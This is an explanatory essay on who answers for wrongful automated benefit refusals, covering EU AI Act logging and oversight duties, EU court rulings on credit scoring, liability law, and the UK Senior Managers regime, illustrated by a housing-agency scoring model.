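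The evidence supports the claim that audit trails are not enough, but there is little evidence that keeping records generally makes people less responsible. That is plausible for some arrangements, such as using the records to grade the staff who write them, or letting organisations decide for themselves whether an audit rule applies. The housing agency could test the claim by introducing the log of opened documents in ten of its 20 teams, chosen at random, and having outsiders recheck 100 refusals from every team. If the teams with the log wrongly refused more claims, that would be some evidence for Heilbrunn's fear.

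Several choices seem to matter more than the number of fields in the log, starting with who reads it. Someone outside the caseworkers' line of management should question a random sample of decisions, with enough time and expertise to do it properly. It is better if the staff do not know that person's views on the model.

An outsider should also define which decisions the rule covers. New York could have required every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it did not need one. Some of those statements would have been wrong, but an employer that filed neither would clearly have broken the rule, and a named person would have had to defend each exemption.

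The hardest choice is whether managers may use the log to discipline staff. If they may, caseworkers have a reason to open payslips without reading them, but if they may not, a caseworker who never opens one has little to fear. A reasonable compromise is to protect people who report their own honest mistakes, but let an investigator use the log when there is evidence of deliberate or repeated neglect that workload does not explain.

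## Can the law fix responsibility before anything goes wrong?

A legislature can decide in advance who will lose a case when a log is missing. It can require one party to keep the records, make one party pay for the harm without an inquiry into everyone's part in it, or require an organisation, before it switches on a system, to name the person who will answer for it. Such rules could spare a claimant much of the work of reconstructing who did what, if they cover the claimant's case.

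### Who must log, keep and explain

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. If the housing agency were in an EU country, its model would be one of these. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, and *Recital 58* on the same site mentions "social and housing assistance". The model would still be high-risk if the decision were left to a caseworker. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler takes over, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal.

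The European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* set out most of the duties relevant to an audit trail, and Article 19 and *Article 86* set out the rest.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help people spot risks and monitor its use |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it |
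| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months; tell people that the system is being used on them |
| 86 | Deployer | Give an affected person a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

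Article 26 might have changed the outcome of the housing case. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. The company's warning that one in five claims just above the cut-off was true could count as such a reason, since a wrongful refusal can cause someone to lose a home. The article also requires overseers to have the necessary authority, so the agency would have had trouble defending its choice of an owner who could not suspend the model.

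### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published a few days before that date, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national regulators as the reasons. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) predicted that most member states would miss the August deadline for appointing regulators.

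If the housing model is on the market before December 2027, the company and the agency have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. A private bank using a credit model that was also on the market by then never has to comply unless the model's design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the old model, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged design.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The regulation did not change it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant who demanded an explanation before then could expect a dispute over whether she had the right yet.

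Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events, according to *Artificial intelligence*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had just reached its final draft in June 2026. Its European counterpart had gone out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

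Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal duties. So the standards committee that decides which events a log should contain influences what evidence will exist when someone challenges a decision years later.

### What the duties leave out

Only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log who verified a result, so the housing model's log would not have to include caseworker 117's number or show which documents the caseworker opened. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

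The provider and the deployer must each keep only the logs "under their control", which is sensible because neither can keep a log it never had. But if the company runs the model on its own servers and the agency runs the review screen, each has to keep only its own part of the record, and the articles do not say who must be able to join the two. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If the agency deleted the log of the April refusals at the end of October, an investigator who arrived the following spring could not check it. The agency would have to argue that six months was "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a system whose decisions people can challenge for longer than that.

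The law covers the policy choices behind the refusal less thoroughly than the events in the software. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, but the logging duties don't require a record of why the policy team chose 70 over 80.

Oversight is difficult to prove as well. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene and to whom they can escalate a problem. Compliance with the duty on over-reliance is even harder to prove, because the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of over-reliance while the deployer controls their workload. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers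 does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

The Commission's examples have a further weakness. A system that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision can be exempt from the high-risk duties because the case handler must review the reports before deciding. The exemption depends on that review, yet Article 12 does not require an exempt system to log anything that might show whether the review happened.

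### Credit scores before the EU's court

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have extended people's rights over automated decisions.

The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have to explain the score, and it would generally not know how the score worked. The court thus put the duty to explain on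 the company that had the evidence, whereas often a supplier keeps the records and someone else has the duty.

On the same reasoning, the housing model's score of 78 could be a decision in its own right, even though the caseworker confirmed the refusal. The claimant would have to show how heavily caseworkers rely on the scores. A single refusal would be weak evidence of that, but if staff confirmed 98 per cent of suggested refusals in under a minute each, the agency would struggle to argue that the scores were only advice.

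The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation. It might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The housing agency could then answer "one employer in March" without mentioning the choice of 70.

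Even this right took years to enforce. An Austrian court had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself, but the Vienna city authority refused to enforce the order because it thought the company had done enough. Neither ruling binds British courts, because Britain had already left the EU. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, which again depends on what the caseworker did in forty seconds.

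### Making the party with the evidence pay

Liability rules, unlike a right to an explanation, decide who bears a loss, and some of them directly penalise missing evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but three provisions make this easier.

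1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.
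3. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else, such as a careless caseworker, also contributed to the harm.

The directive does not help the woman who lost her housing benefit. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover lost income alone, so her claim would fail before the court considered any log.

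Suppose instead that the refusal led to her eviction and diagnosed depression. She could then try to sue the software company, though she might have trouble showing that a scoring tool was unsafe in the directive's sense. If the company refused to produce its release notes on how version 4.2 treats former employers, the court would presume a defect. But the disclosure rule would not help her if the missing record were the agency's log of opened files, because the agency did not make the product and would not be the defendant.

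The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have come closer. It could have covered fault-based claims for any loss that national law recognised, and it would have let courts order deployers as well as providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a party failed to comply, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

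The proposal had a serious gap, though. According to its preamble, there was no need to cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only provided advice, because the damage could be traced to a human act. The housing agency would have argued that caseworker 117 made such an assessment by confirming the refusal with a single recorded click, and that argument could have kept the refusal outside a law written for decisions that are hard to trace.

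The GDPR is probably more useful to her than either directive. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to show that they have complied, and it allows compensation for financial loss. The EU's court has held that once there is a breach, the organisation must prove that it was not at fault. The agency's payroll data were wrong, so it would have to explain what it did to check them, and a missing log would count against it. She would still have to prove her loss and that the breach caused it.

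If she only wants her arrears, she might need none of this. A benefits tribunal that looks at the facts afresh can restore her payments based on her payslips, without finding out why the agency got it wrong.

### Bills before the US Congress

Two US Senate bills would place liability on different parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place mainly if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shift more of the risk to professionals such as doctors. It would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors made when those professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information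 about how the models work.

### What a missing log is worth

A presumption is supposed to give institutions a reason to keep evidence. How strong a reason depends on how many people complain. Suppose that the agency loses every challenged refusal for which it has no log. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people challenge, *w* the share of those challenges the agency would win if it had the log, and *L* the average sum at stake. The log is then worth

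*a* × *w* × *L*

to the agency for each refusal. If 5 per cent of claimants challenge a refusal, the agency would win 80 per cent of the cases and the average sum is £1,500, the log is worth £60 per refusal. If only 1 per cent challenge, it is worth £12.

Because of the middle term, a presumption gives the worst agencies the least incentive to keep a log. An agency that mostly refuses false claims has a high *w* and a good reason to keep its log. But if the log would show caseworkers approving refusals without reading them, *w* is near zero and the agency loses little by not having one. The presumption still protects claimants when a log is missing, but these agencies need a separate penalty for not keeping one. The AI Act leaves each EU country to decide how far to fine its own public authorities.

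### A name on file at the regulator

British financial regulation goes further and identifies a responsible individual in advance. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, the UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms.

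Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior posts. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. Firms themselves certify every year that other staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Nearly all employees must follow basic conduct rules.

If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area by showing that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Under Parliament's original test, managers would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in May 2016, two months after the regime began, Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator. If the evidence is missing, the regulator now fails to prove its case, although a manager with no record of having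 done anything is still in a difficult position.

The best-known technology case involves TSB, a bank that moved about five million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many could not use their accounts properly, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised the company building and running the platform. In particular, he had relied on that company's assurances that it was ready without making sure they were well founded.

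The regulator already knew who was responsible for the technology, because Abarca's name was on file. It then had to answer harder questions: what the supplier had told the bank, what Abarca did about it and what a competent person would have done. His penalty still came five years after the failure.

Such penalties are rare. In an earlier and more famous case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but that fine was for his own misconduct rather than a failure to supervise others. The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful, or that cases are too hard to prove. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour, but the Authority supervises those firms, which may have influenced their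 answers.

The regime has no separate post for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in its *AI Update* (2024) that managers' existing responsibilities include any AI used in the part of the business they run. The head of operations will often be responsible for the technology and the chief risk officer for controlling its risks, while whoever runs lending remains responsible for loans. This avoids creating a "head of AI" whom everyone else can blame, but a bank's credit model might fall under all three managers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance about AI the FCA expects senior managers to obtain.

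The regime does not cover a housing agency. If a similar one did, the head of policy would have a filed statement covering the cut-off, and a regulator could ask directly what that person did when the company's warning arrived.

### A named person for frontier AI

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the companies building the most advanced AI models. Every consequential decision would have a named person attached to it, including the smaller decisions that lead up to a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. The proposal appeared in October 2026, a month after leaders of several of these companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast.

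Before acting, the company would write a record stating who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The record would therefore show who overrode any warning. The company would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

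Rosenbacke and colleagues also try to make empty answers easy to recognise. A company that claims to be in control must provide a named person, a date and a number that outsiders can measure. It must also have a power to stop the system, and someone must have used or tested that power under independent observation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an honest admission that the company has not yet stopped anything, but not a description of a process.

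One proposal is a register for AI agents, which may keep running after the person who set them up has left. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and only the permissions it needs for that purpose. It would stop on a set date unless somebody renewed it. An expiry date would also have helped with the cut-off of 70, which the policy team kept after the warning without leaving a log entry. If the setting had expired every six months, somebody would have had to sign for 70 again in March, with the warning on file.

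The proposal is untested. The evidence for it is a list of fifty older mechanisms, from the referee to the flight recorder, that Rosenbacke and colleagues chose themselves. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The group describes the proposal as a start and accepts that voluntary publication will not bind unwilling companies.

It also becomes weaker when they extend it from AI companies to the banks, hospitals and ministries that use the models. There, the record would show who acted on the model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened. In the housing agency, that person would again be caseworker 117. They also recommend counting how often staff overrule the system, but this count has the same flaws as any other override rate.

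### Scapegoats and owners without power

If a rule only required a name on each decision, the agency could comply by putting the caseworker's name on every refusal, and the caseworker would answer for a cut-off they had the least influence over. British regulators reduce this danger by attaching responsibility to senior posts, and Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want the named person to be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful. In the housing case, a better rule would require a name for each choice that affects many claims. The head of policy would then be responsible for the cut-off, and whoever set staffing levels would be responsible for the workload. This is close to the idea of making someone responsible for the results of a whole batch.

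Seniority does not guarantee power, as the official owner of the housing model shows. Before any claimant loses her benefit, the agency can test the owner's power by having the owner switch the model off on an ordinary working day while an outsider watches. If the owner has to call the procurement department, the agency has named the wrong person or withheld the necessary authority.

Personal exposure can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much to lose will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. In a benefits agency, the direction of the distortion would depend on which mistakes others notice. Wrongful payments appear in fraud statistics and newspapers, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. A named head of policy might therefore lower the cut-off to 60 and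 refuse more true claims.

Their remedy is to judge whether the person considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, regardless of how the decision turned out. This is fairer, and it gives people a defence when a reasonable decision has a bad result. But it again requires a detailed record, which tempts people to write for the reviewer. A paragraph explaining why the agency "carefully considered" a warning may be no better evidence of real consideration than a click.

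### When someone else pays

Liability encourages care only if the person or organisation that could have prevented the harm pays for it. Suppose correcting the model's treatment of former employers would cost the software company £200,000, while insurance against the resulting claims costs £20,000 a year. The company may buy the insurance instead. An insurer can counteract this by charging careless companies more or by demanding tests and logs before it offers cover, but it must be able to tell careful companies from careless ones, which will be difficult for a new kind of AI system with few past claims.

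British financial regulators forbid firms to insure themselves against regulatory fines or to pay an employee's fine, so the fine falls on the firm or person the regulator penalised. By contrast, when a public agency pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers. The team responsible for the policy may hardly notice the payments unless they come out of its own budget or a named person has to explain them.

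Payment can also end a dispute before anyone has explained what went wrong. In November 2020 the Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt without admitting liability. People got money back, but the public learned who had removed the legal warning from the Cabinet papers only because a later government set up a Royal Commission.

This does not justify making people wait for compensation until an inquiry has finished. New Zealand has separated compensation from investigation since the 1990s. Its accident compensation scheme pays people injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for damages. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about their care. The housing agency could likewise pay arrears and a fixed sum as soon as it found that a refusal was wrong, and would still owe the claimant an explanation.

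### What the trail would still have to show

If the law assigns responsibility in advance, investigators have fewer questions to answer, but the remaining ones are as difficult as before. Each row of the table assumes that the law has adopted the rule in the first column.

| Rule set in advance | What nobody needs to prove | What the records must still show |
|---|---|---|
| The agency compensates every wrongful refusal, whoever was at fault | Who made each choice and what they knew | That she was entitled to the benefit, and what she lost |
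| The software company is liable for a defective model | That anyone at the company was careless | Which version ran, what it did with the payroll data and what harm followed |
| The agency loses if its log of opened files is missing | That the caseworker ignored the payslips | Nothing for this dispute, but the agency needs the log in order to win |
| A named manager answers for the cut-off | Who held the responsibility | What warnings arrived, what the manager could have done and what the manager did |

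The first rule would suit this claimant best. She could recover her money with a payslip and a refusal letter, and nobody would need to calculate the caseworker's share of responsibility. It would help anyone else in the batch of 412 whose old employer also reported late less, because they may not know they have a claim. To find them, the agency would need to know which version of the model scored each person, which payroll entry raised the score and when the employer corrected it.
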